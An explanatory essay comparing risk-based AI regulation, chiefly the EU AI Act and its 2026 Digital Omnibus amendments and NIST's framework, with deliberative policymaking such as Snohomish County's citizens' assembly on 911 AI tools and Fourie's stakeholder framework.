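# Deliberative approaches to AI policymaking and how they compare with risk-based regulation

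## What risk-based regulation and public deliberation are

Risk-based regulation and public deliberation are two broad methods governments use to decide what rules should apply to artificial intelligence. In risk-based regulation, which most AI laws follow, officials judge how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be, and apply stricter rules to riskier systems. In deliberative approaches, a government brings together officials, experts, affected people or randomly selected residents to hear evidence, debate, and then advise on or decide what the government should do. Some proponents of deliberation want it to replace risk-based regulation, while others want governments to use both.

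The question of whether Snohomish County, north of Seattle, should use AI to help with emergency calls shows the difference between risk-based regulation and public deliberation. Humans still answer 911 there, and an AI tool called Cora helps them work out what to ask the caller, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A second system, Ava, answers the non-emergency line and transfers any emergencies to a human dispatcher, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*.

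A risk assessor would start by asking how often the tool gets a call wrong and what happens to the caller when it does. Danish research on a tool from the company Corti, mentioned in The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage divert 911 medical calls* (2026), showed that it could detect cardiac arrest faster than human dispatchers, though with more false positives. The assessor would therefore weigh at least two errors: a missed arrest, which can be fatal, and a false alarm, which may tie up an ambulance that somebody else needs. With enough recorded calls, she could estimate how often each occurs.

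In spring 2026, 29 county residents chosen by lot reviewed the same tools and raised different concerns. One said that in an emergency you would want to trust a human mind. Another raised implicit bias, and several worried that AI would replace the operators. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system whose audited error rate exceeded 15%, while others favored a limit closer to 5%. An assessor can measure a system's error rate but can't tell from that measurement whether the limit should be 5% or 15%.

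### From a risk estimate to a duty

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). When both are numbers, the usual method is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100 and a one-in-two chance of losing $20 are then the same risk, $10, even though most people would feel differently about them.

Regulators turn an estimate like this into a demand on somebody in a few steps. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, found the same core elements in regulators' frameworks for food, finance and the environment. The regulator sets its objectives, which identify what the risks threaten, and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then scores each firm or activity on the dangers built into the business and how well the managers control them. The score may be simply high, medium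 or low, though the UK's financial regulator of the time used fifteen categories. Finally, the regulator directs its inspectors and enforcement budget to where the scores are highest.

That account is mostly about supervision. In an interview for The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, Julia Black says that risk also shapes the rules. Lawmakers use it to decide which activities the law covers and which of those carry heavier duties. The alternative is to make rules and inspections uniform, such as a speed limit that stays the same in fog or a yearly inspection for every premises. Black argues for targeting because regulators never have enough staff to look at everything and will set priorities anyway, sometimes bad ones. For example, one legal services regulator told her that its staff had been spending most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside.

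Risk-based rules can treat similar emergency-call tools differently. On the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a tool that listens to a live call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency counts as high-risk. A tool that transcribes the call and picks out keywords does not, because it neither evaluates nor classifies the call. Whether Cora would count as high-risk in Europe depends on how much it evaluates or classifies calls. EU lawmakers explained in a recital, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, that the high-risk emergency-call systems "make decisions in very critical situations for the life and health of persons". This reason concerns the severity of possible harm and includes no estimate of how often the systems go wrong.

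Even a perfect estimate would leave the regulator with a choice to make. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese worked through an example in The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019). A regulator can take only one of four options, and knows every figure with near certainty:

| Option | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Risk removed | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
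| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

The risk removed is the probability of the harm times its size. A regulator who targets the biggest hazard picks A, one who targets the biggest risk picks C, and one who wants the most benefit for the money picks D. A regulator who considers any risk above $20 unacceptable picks B, C and D. All of these choices are "risk-based", and the table gives no basis for preferring one. Coglianese concludes that "risk-informed" would be the better name, since the principle for choosing has to come from policy or ethics. The argument over 5% and 15% in Snohomish County was about a principle of this kind.

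Real estimates are also much less reliable than the ones in the table. Black and Baldwin note that regulators often deal with events too rare to yield a reliable probability, and that a score can look certain even when the person who assigned it had doubts. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further, arguing that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the impact, so "risk" is the wrong word for them.

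### The stages of policymaking

Risk-based regulation and public deliberation compete at only some stages of policymaking. The first stage is choosing the problem, such as whether the trouble with 911 is that calls wait too long or that callers do not trust what answers them. The next is choosing an instrument, which could be a ban, a licence, a duty to disclose, a public audit or nothing. Officials then write the rules, including the error rate at which a system must be taken out of service, and enforce them. Later, they review the results and change what did not work.

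Black and Baldwin divide the later part of this process into five tasks: detecting bad behaviour, developing tools to respond to it, using them in enforcement, assessing the results and modifying the approach. They treat choosing objectives as logically prior to all five, but admit that in practice regulators often trim their objectives to what they think they can achieve.

Risk assessment is used mostly in the middle and late stages, when there is something to measure. Deliberation fits most obviously at the start, and again wherever a rule needs a threshold that measurement alone cannot set. The two can overlap, because people taking part in deliberation may ask for risk-based regulation. The residents in Snohomish County wanted a standing oversight board, and one of them told KNKX that the board should classify each AI system by risk and plan the audits.

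### What counts as deliberation

Deliberation is discussion in which people receive evidence, give each other reasons and may change their minds before they advise or decide. Many practitioners distinguish it from dialogue, which may aim only at mutual understanding. According to Tufts University's *Deliberative democracy*, deliberation differs because it produces a group decision, such as a jury's verdict.

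Governments have older ways of asking the public, and each lacks some part of this. A poll records the opinions people happen to hold when the phone rings. On Cora, most residents would presumably have had none, since even the assembly's members were surprised to learn that the county used it. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* page draws the contrast as one between public judgement and public opinion. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.)

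Anyone can respond to a written consultation, so the responses come from people with the time and motive to write, who never have to answer one another. Public meetings have a similar problem. Mackey Guenther, who used to gather feedback on planning for a city in the county and later helped run the assembly, told KNKX that older, retired homeowners often dominate such exercises while younger working families stay away.

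A referendum reaches every voter and can bind the government, but it fixes the wording in advance. A voter who would accept a 5% error limit but not a 15% one can only vote yes or no on the number on the ballot, and may have heard no evidence about either. An assembly avoids these problems, but its twenty-nine members are a far smaller sample than a decent poll would use, and nobody else in the county gets a vote.

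Two different practices are called "deliberative". In stakeholder deliberation, the organisers invite people because of what they do or what they stand to lose. For a tool used on emergency calls, they might invite dispatchers, paramedics, the software company, privacy lawyers and groups for deaf callers. In a citizens' assembly, members are chosen by lottery, represent only themselves and have no job or contract that depends on the outcome. According to OECD (2025) guidelines, stakeholders find it easier to take part because they have dedicated resources and clear interests. In a summary of its guidelines, the OECD says that stakeholders bring expert knowledge and can mobilise support for a policy, while citizens bring a wider range of views, including some that officials rarely hear. Because of these differences, evidence that one kind of group works well is weak evidence about the other.

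### How a citizens' assembly works

Assemblies are also called citizens' juries, panels, councils and civic assemblies. Academics tend to call them "deliberative mini-publics". *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a mini-public as a process in which randomly selected members of a population weigh in on a policy question on its behalf. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, sets out the usual sequence. It is an advocate's account of good practice, and real assemblies fall short of it.

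1. A public authority sets the mandate. It asks a neutral question about a defined problem and commits itself publicly to responding. The mandate also limits what members can talk about. In Snohomish County, where the organisers called it the remit, one member complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental impact of data centres, as Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, reported.

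2. An organiser independent of the authority sends invitations to a large random sample, somewhere between 2,000 and 30,000 people according to DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*.

3. The organiser holds a second lottery among those who volunteer, with quotas for gender, age, location and some marker of social class, so that the group resembles the population. This is sortition. Local assemblies usually have 25 to 40 members, and national ones in Ireland and France have had 100 to 185. Young, rural and poorer people are less likely to accept, so organisers may post extra letters to areas where few reply, and they pay members for their time ($500 each in Snohomish County). Quotas correct only for the traits on the list. People with strong feelings about AI may well be likelier to volunteer, and some organisers also balance the group by attitude to the topic.

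4. Members learn. They get a briefing of 50 to 200 pages, question speakers with opposing views, and can ask for speakers of their own choosing.

5. They deliberate, mostly in small groups with a facilitator, and weigh what each option would cost and whom it would affect. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days for the whole process, and national assemblies have tended to take 15 to 25.

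6. They draft recommendations, usually in their own words and over several rounds. The authority may see a draft and ask what a passage means, but the members have the last word on the text.

7. They vote on each recommendation. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* gives 75–80% support as the bar for inclusion in the final report, and Snohomish County used 80%. A bar that high filters out proposals that split the group, including some that a comfortable majority wanted.

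8. The authority replies. In DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* the standard is a public response that lists which recommendations the government will carry out and which it will not, with reasons, followed by a progress report after three months and then every six. What the government in fact does, from a polite letter to a change in the law, is the assembly's uptake.

Most of the doubt concerns the last step, because an assembly normally only advises. A council can reject all of its advice, even after promising to take it seriously.

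### Two senses of legitimacy

Advocates of assemblies often say that assemblies make decisions more legitimate, which can mean two things. A decision has normative legitimacy if the people who made it had the right to make it and did so in a way that those subject to it have reason to accept. It has perceived legitimacy if people do accept that it was rightly made.

Rightfulness and acceptance don't always go together. If Snohomish County had run a flawless assembly on emergency calls but no one outside the room had heard of it, the decision might have become more rightful but no more accepted. If the county had instead picked 29 agreeable residents and publicised them well, acceptance might have risen without good reason.

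Each sense also needs its own kind of evidence. Surveys and experiments can measure perceived legitimacy. DemocracyNext's guide cites a 2020 Pew survey on attitudes to citizens' assemblies in general, in which an average of 77% of respondents across France, Germany, the UK and the US thought it important for governments to create them. But a survey cannot settle whether 29 people drawn by lot have any right to speak for a county, which is a matter for argument. The same is true of a risk regulator's claim to authority, which usually rests on expertise and a mandate from elected lawmakers. How much the public trusts a regulator may not reflect how strong that claim is.

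### Where the deliberative approach came from

In policy studies, the idea goes back to the argumentative turn, named after *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis and Planning*, a 1993 collection edited by Frank Fischer and John Forester. Policy analysts at the time saw themselves as technicians who calculated the best option and handed it to politicians. Fischer and Forester held that analysts' work is argument throughout. An analyst who decides what the problem is, which costs count and how to present the result is already making a case, and other people should be able to answer it. On that view, including more people in the argument improves the analysis as well as its reception.

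Risk-based regulation also grew more popular in the 1990s. Fry traces this to Britain, where policymakers wanted to relieve industry of what they saw as too much regulation and to put scarce resources where they mattered most.

Assemblies have a partly separate history, which practitioners like to trace to ancient Athens, where many public offices were filled by lot. Of the modern models, the planning cell originated in Germany, the consensus conference in Denmark and the citizens' assembly in Canada, according to Česnulaitytė, writing for the OECD. The OECD counts only cases that meet three criteria, which Chwalisz lists as representativeness, deliberation and impact. Its first database had 289 cases up to 2019, and the later one has 733 from 1979 to 2023. More than 80,000 randomly selected people in OECD member countries had taken part by 2023, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation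 and deliberation*. The busiest year was 2021, with 62 cases. Of the 148 cases recorded from 2021 to 2023, 70% were local or regional and 41% dealt with the environment.

For Germany, *2025 review* (2026) reports 58 assemblies launched or completed in 2025, below the peak of 76 in 2022, and more than 400 in all.

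## The case for regulating AI by level of risk

Regulation by level of risk is already law in the European Union, whereas a citizens' assembly normally only advises. Its defenders argue on practical grounds that regulators should spend their effort on the AI systems that could do the most harm, an extension of Julia Black's argument for targeting scarce inspectors. In Fry's summary of the rest of the argument, sorting systems by risk lets officials reduce the gravest harms, such as those to life and fundamental rights, while harmless systems reach the market without regulatory burdens and society keeps their benefits.

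Defenders also argue that risk-based regulation helps firms and courts. A company that can find its product on a published list knows its duties before it spends money on development. Most of these duties are concrete, such as keeping logs or writing technical documentation, so a judge can check whether the company performed them more easily than whether it listened to the public enough.

Under ordinary liability law, an injured person sues after the harm has happened. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski notes in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that AI arguably strains this model, so it is no surprise that American and European lawmakers turned to risk rules. For instance, a rejected job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and so never sue.

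The principle can also restrain regulators. In July 2026, the EU amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One amendment narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a part that can make a whole AI system high-risk. Lawmakers said the old wording could extend the high-risk class further than a risk-based approach would justify.

### The four tiers

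The Act sorts AI mainly by its use, and a single school could own software from every tier. The duties and education uses below follow Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education-technology firms. The chatbot and the spam filter are examples added here.

| Tier | Example in a school | What the law demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that infers pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use it | February 2025 |
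| High-risk | Software that marks exams or decides who gets a place | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and more | December 2027 |
| Transparency | A chatbot that answers parents' questions | People must learn that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter on the school's email | Almost nothing | – |

The tiers can overlap because transparency duties apply regardless of a system's risk class. A chatbot that also decided admissions would have to meet both the transparency rules and the rules for high-risk systems. Fines also vary by tier, with a ceiling of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

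Lawmakers can add to the top tier, and they did so in the Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the ban if its system exists to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them out of the system and the company has no reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to make them.

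### How a system becomes high-risk

One way AI can qualify as high-risk is under product safety law. This applies if the AI is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device or a lift that already needs an outside safety assessment. Since the Omnibus, a feature that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger somebody.

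The other route is a list, Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended. It names uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and the sorting of emergency calls. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use only if it falls within those areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how far people depend on the system's result, how much power the user has over them, how easily the result can be reversed and what harm the system has already done. The criteria also include how much good the system might do, contrary to a common complaint that the Act ignores benefits. The Act doesn't assign a number or weight to any of them. After the Commission adds a use, the European Parliament or the national governments have three months to object.

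A system on the list is exempt if its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, decides that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for this exemption. The provider records its reasons and registers the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasons later.

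Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidance, describes the exemption as narrow. But the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, which draws on interviews with AI developers, sellers and users, warns that the Act's broad definitions of "AI system" and "high-risk" could create loopholes. This concern seems reasonable because the company with the most to gain from the exemption is the first to decide whether it applies.

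A company that wants to sell European emergency services a tool for ranking calls by urgency must first set up a risk management system and keep it running for as long as the product exists. As Fry describes it, the company must identify risks to health, safety and rights and estimate how likely each is, both when dispatchers use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. The company must also use suitable training data, document the design, build in logs and human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

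The tool must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets all these requirements. The company would do this assessment itself, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. It then signs a declaration, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it. After that, it must monitor the tool, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if the design changes substantially.

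None of this is compulsory yet. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were due in February 2026 but were still a draft that summer. Firms can look up the list today, but they have had to plan around changing dates and unfinished guidance, which weakens the claim that this approach makes duties predictable.

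### Models with no single purpose

Sorting by purpose doesn't work for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because the same model can write a poem or rank emergency calls. The Act therefore sets separate duties for the companies that develop these models. The companies must generally document the model, give businesses that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

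Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole, must also test their models for those dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold, one of the few hard numbers in the Act, measures the computing used in training, which is at best a rough guide to the harm the model could cause.

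The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. The Omnibus also gave it sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, its officials can enter business premises, copy records and impose fines. They must send the company their preliminary findings before finding a breach, and publish the decision afterwards. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise any fine. A company that thinks the officials misread its duties can therefore take the question to a judge, which is the best support for the argument about courts.

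### NIST's voluntary alternative

The United States has no federal law like this. Its best-known federal guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 for voluntary use. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it makes somebody responsible for AI risks, works out where a system will operate and who it could hurt, tests the system, and decides which risks to deal with first.

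NIST chose not to prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to accept to achieve its goals. Two American counties could therefore both follow its framework and run the same 911 tool, one with an error limit of 5% and the other with 15%.

The EU's AI Act also sets no error limit for such a tool. The provider has to declare how accurate the tool is and judge the remaining risk acceptable. But a European authority will be able to reject that judgement, order the tool off the market and defend the order in court. NIST's framework gives nobody that power, though an organisation can adopt it immediately and adapt it to its own work, without waiting for standards or a regulator.

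### Where outsiders get a say

The AI Act has several openings for people outside government, and they differ a good deal in how much power they give.

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the requirement that deals most directly with the people affected. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires most public bodies and private providers of public services to complete one before they first use a system listed in Annex III. The same applies to firms that use such systems to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority, but do not need its approval.

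The article does not require organisations to consult these groups. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, says only that organisations could involve the groups' representatives where appropriate. An emergency service could therefore complete its assessment without consulting any deaf callers. The Omnibus reduced the paperwork by letting organisations reuse parts of their existing data protection assessments, but it added no duty to consult. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, also criticise the scope, arguing that AI affects more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

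The advisory forum gives outsiders a permanent role in advising the Commission and the board of national authorities. The Commission chooses its members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum provides technical advice and can write opinions when either body asks for them. This is a weak form of stakeholder deliberation, since the Commission picks the members and neither body has to follow their advice.

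Written consultations are open to more people. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems, for example, were open to comment until 23 July 2026. Gowling WLG points out that the guidelines will not bind anyone unless the Court of Justice affirms them, so a commenter who persuades the Commission changes only its official interpretation of the law.

Stakeholders have sometimes influenced what the Act requires. It originally required providers and users of AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In the Omnibus, lawmakers reduced this to a duty to take measures that support literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. They cited experience shared by stakeholders and the burden on smaller businesses. Those stakeholders presumably included businesses that were subject to the duty.

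Outsiders came closest to writing rules in the code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and close to a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on successive drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025. A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties, provided the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. This gave outsiders real influence over what the largest AI companies do, but signing is voluntary, and the Omnibus took away the Commission's power to approve such a code by a binding act. The stated reason was that codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

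None of the participants in these processes are chosen by lot. Most already have a professional reason to follow AI policy, and the Commission, the lawmakers or the organisation using the system makes the final decision.

### What the approach leaves out

Kaminski's main complaint is that risk regulation typically takes for granted that people will adopt a technology and then tries to repair it, a habit for which she borrows Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist". She was writing about the draft Act, and a defender can answer that the final one bans a list of practices, including the two from this December, but that answers her only for the practices on the list. A company whose exam-marking software meets the requirements may sell it, and no regulator ever has to decide whether schools should let machines mark exams. Some residents in Snohomish County had the same kind of doubt about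 whether AI should be used for emergency calls.

Risk regulation also does little for someone who has already been hurt. Kaminski observes that it usually provides no compensation, and that the version lawmakers favour for AI lacks the feedback of liability law, where each new lawsuit can reveal a harm that no one had planned for. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers to report serious incidents and by letting an affected person complain to an authority or demand an explanation of a decision based on a system listed in Annex III. However, the fines that the AI Office collects under its new powers go into the EU's budget rather than to the people harmed.

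Defenders reply that other laws should handle compensation, and the EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Those rules deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

A deeper objection, from Kaminski, is that risk regulation suits problems people can quantify and tends to hide other harms, along with the marginalised people who often suffer them. Fry similarly argues that every calculation of risk rests on a view about whose interests matter most, and so reproduces existing inequalities.

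Defenders can reply that the EU's AI Act involves very little calculation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that a breach of legal duties protecting fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident", just as a death does. The criteria for extending Annex III include imbalances of power, which nobody expects to measure in money. This reply works, but it weakens the defenders' first argument for the approach, that enforcement goes where harm is greatest. Officials can't demonstrate that if they list systems without measuring the harm. The Act's scope raises the same doubt, because it exempts AI made exclusively for military or national security purposes, however dangerous. The exemption reflects the limits of the EU's powers rather than a finding that the risk is low.

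There is also no agreement on what "risk-based" means. Fry found that regulators use the term for very different practices. EU countries apply the same food safety law, for instance, and still measure and evaluate the risks in different ways. Kaminski identifies at least four models:

- the heavily quantitative risk assessment that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s
- democratic oversight, as under a US environmental law that makes agencies study and publish a project's likely effects before they decide
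- the British practice of directing regulators' effort to the largest risks
- the internal risk management of organisations, for which NIST writes standards

Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, sees a split between people who want to calculate risk and people who think it emerges from social and political dialogue. About a third of 35 prominent sets of AI principles called for "risk management", but most of these didn't make clear what it involves. He prefers dialogue for AI because he thinks the greatest dangers are human ones, such as unfairness, and because the technology changes too fast for fixed measures. He accepts that the results would be less predictable, though many firms want predictability from risk-based rules.

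The confusion over the label probably matters little to a company trying to comply, since it has to follow the statute, not a theory of risk. It matters more for broad claims that risk-based regulation works, because success in keeping salmonella out of meat, where inspectors can test for the bacteria, is weak evidence that the approach works for hiring software. Supporters of public deliberation also need not reject all risk regulation, because Budish's version and the environmental one both leave room for the public.

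Martin Ebers, a law professor, shares some of these criticisms but still argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, and that the Act often fails to follow it. He says lawmakers chose the high-risk uses with little empirical evidence and fixed the categories in advance. As a result, a fairly harmless tool in a listed area can face heavy duties while a more dangerous one elsewhere faces none. Ebers thinks officials can fix much of this without a new law, through guidelines, technical standards and the Commission's power to amend the list.

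That power covers only the eight areas, so regulating a dangerous use outside them would still need new legislation. Within them, better evidence could make the Act less crude, and the Act already does part of what Ebers wants by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk. His remedy does less to address Fry's concern that the people who define risk leave out marginalised groups, because more data on the harms officials already recognise would not bring anyone new into the discussion. Like Ebers, she would keep the risk-based model, but she suggests making it more responsive and combining it with other regulatory tools.

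## The case for deliberation among officials, experts and affected people

*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025), from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, describes a form of stakeholder deliberation in which officials discuss an AI system's effects with experts, its developers and the people it affects, and then decide whether and how to act. Governments could combine this procedure with risk-based regulation.

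Fourie offers the framework as a complement to risk-based law, and his university's Policy Innovation Lab describes it the same way. He thinks governments should keep the risk-based approach and even deepen it. A government that adopted the framework would still need something like the EU's AI Act. The framework is most useful when officials do not yet know whether a new system calls for a law, a grant, a warning or no action.

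### From limiting risk to widening freedom

Fourie starts from people and what they are free to do, whereas most work on "responsible AI" starts from the system and what might go wrong with it. He distinguishes two kinds of freedom, drawing on philosophers including Isaiah Berlin, Amartya Sen and Charles Taylor. Freedom as capability covers the internal conditions that enable a person or organisation to act, such as health or education. Freedom as opportunity is the absence of outside constraints on their options. An AI tutor that teaches a girl to write well adds to her capability, while admissions software that rejects applicants from her district takes away opportunity. She needs both, because being able to write well is of little use to her if she has nowhere to use the skill.

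Companies also appeal to freedom. Fourie cites OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint* from January 2025, which calls for predictable rules and for developers and users to be free to direct the company's tools as they see fit. This kind of freedom is mostly freedom from interference. Under Fourie's wider definition, a rule that restricts a company can increase freedom overall, and he warns that industry self-regulation may simply benefit the industry.

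Fourie's main criticism of the EU's AI Act is that it has no mechanism for assessing a system's benefits to society alongside its risks. Even the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision, exist to manage uncertainty and reduce compliance burdens. Fourie finds the same bias in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which justified the law by listing six problems. Two were risks from AI, and three concerned compliance, legal uncertainty and differing national rules. Only the remaining one was about Europe missing out on AI's benefits, and the Commission framed it as a matter of global competitiveness.

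This criticism is partly wrong, because the Commission must consider likely benefits before adding a use to the high-risk list. But a hospital deciding whether to use a particular listed system must assess how it could harm people's rights, and has no matching duty to assess its benefits.

Ebers defends risk-based regulation but faults the Act for not properly weighing risks against benefits. He points out that people take risks to gain something, so a regulator who counts only harms can't tell which risks are acceptable. He would also count what society loses by using AI too little. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported his paper, and its members would presumably welcome such a rule, but his argument is sound regardless.

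### From calculation to discussion

The framework also changes how officials make decisions. In what Fourie calls technical policymaking, they treat a decision as a problem that experts can solve with enough data. He thinks deliberation works better when a problem is complex, ambiguous and contested, an idea he takes partly from Fischer and Forester's argumentative turn. Heavy use of AI at work is one such problem, because it may make people more productive now but less skilled later.

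Existing tests of AI systems give officials little help with questions like this. Fourie cites Griffin and Jacobs's review of about 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single evaluation could reliably measure a system's impact on society. A test can measure how often a chatbot gets its facts wrong, but not how AI-assisted misinformation changes public opinion.

Deliberation probably helps more with disagreement than with uncertainty. Nurses, patients and engineers are no better than anyone else at predicting how skilled the workforce will be in ten years. In the first version of the paper, posted in August 2025, Fourie conceded that accurate prediction is close to impossible, but he hoped that a varied group would at least correct some of its members' blind spots.

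### Three spaces and five groups

Fourie divides the process into three "spaces", two of which he takes from the political scientist Vivien Schmidt. Each space has a sequence of topics and produces its own documents, so the whole process runs from a mandate to a decision record.

Participants first settle the rules and procedures in the coordinative space. In the communicative space, they argue about what the system means for people's lives, including what should count as a benefit. These two spaces come from Schmidt. Fourie adds a decision space, where the argument has to stop, officials choose a response and somebody becomes accountable for it.

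Five groups take part, among them officials, experts, the system's developers and the people it affects. Developers are present throughout, including when participants set the rules and when officials make the decision.

Fourie uses the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that the United Nations adopted in 2015, as the starting point for discussion. In the August version, he turned most of them into 14 headings, seven on capabilities (prosperity, nutrition, health, education, water, energy and housing) and seven on opportunities (employment, innovation, socio-economic equality, gender equality, the environment, government and safety). He chose the goals because no other statement of what societies should aim for is as widely accepted internationally, but he admits that they were not written with AI in mind. For example, none of the 14 headings is about privacy, so participants would have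 to raise it themselves.

Participants then judge how the system affects people's freedom under each goal, on a scale from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables".

For the response itself, Fourie sets out a table of options. Its columns follow Christopher Hood's 1983 classification of what governments have to work with, which is information, legal authority, money and their own staff and institutions. The rows show how hard the government pushes. This version gives one of his examples for each combination:

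| Level | Information | Authority | Money | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Public awareness campaign | National AI strategy | Pilot grants | Temporary taskforce |
| Steering | Voluntary transparency register | Certification with soft enforcement | Tax credits | Semi-independent oversight body |
| Compulsory | Mandatory impact assessment | Law restricting harmful uses | Grants tied to compliance | Permanent regulator |
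| Command | Mandatory disclosure portal | Treaty commitments on AI rights | Large shifts in public spending | State-owned AI infrastructure |

Most of the AI Act belongs in the compulsory row. Officials who start from this table, rather than from the Act's tiers, can consider paying for something or building it as well as imposing legal duties.

### A constructed example: AI triage in public clinics

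In this hypothetical example, a provincial health department runs public clinics for two million people. A company offers it software that asks arriving patients about their symptoms and ranks the patients by urgency, a job that 600 intake clerks do now.

The department first gives the group a mandate to advise, within four months, on whether and how the province should respond to AI triage. In the coordinative space, the participants agree on who will attend and what evidence they need. The company asks to keep its error rates confidential, but the others refuse and write into the rules that it must disclose its pilot results.

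In the communicative space, they choose four of the goals as starting points and record a judgement on each.

| Starting point | Judgement | Reason recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Clearly enables | In the pilot, urgent patients waited 20 minutes instead of 50 |
| Employment | Clearly constrains | Most of the 600 clerks would lose their posts |
| Education | Between the two | Senior nurses have more time to teach, but junior ones get less practice at judging urgency |
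| Equality | Disputed: "clearly enables" (company), "clearly constrains" (patients' groups) | The software applies the same criteria to everyone, but understands only two of the province's five languages |

In the decision space, the department considers a ban, voluntary guidance and doing nothing. It settles on a grant that will pay for clinics' software only if the software works in all five languages and a member of staff remains at the desk. In the decision record, the department gives its reasons, explains why it refused the clerks' request for a guarantee of no job losses, and sets a review after a year.

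A risk assessor would probably have found the language problem too, because it causes errors. She would have had less reason to consider the clerks, who are most likely to lose their jobs if the software works perfectly.

### How well the framework holds up

Fourie reports no trial, so nobody knows whether a real group could complete the process or whether its advice would differ from what officials would have decided alone. The AI Act's high-risk duties are just as untried, but that doesn't favour either approach. A department could test the process cheaply by asking two separate groups to examine the same tool and comparing their judgements. If the judgements differed widely, the outcome would depend more on who took part than on the tool.

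Officials also keep the final decision. In the clinic example, the department could listen for four months and then buy the software with no conditions. Fourie's defenders can argue that officials should have this power, because voters can remove a government but not a panel of stakeholders. A published decision record would make it more embarrassing to ignore a strong objection, but a department that wanted the software badly enough could still record some reasons and go ahead.

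Including the developers is harder to justify, but a discussion without them would be badly informed because they know how the system works and where it fails. In Fourie's August version, experts, developers and affected people each completed the assessment separately before anyone compared the results, and the experts could not work for the developer. This safeguard stops a confident engineer from talking a patient out of her view. It does not address the coordinative and decision spaces, where a company stands to gain more even though it has less to explain.

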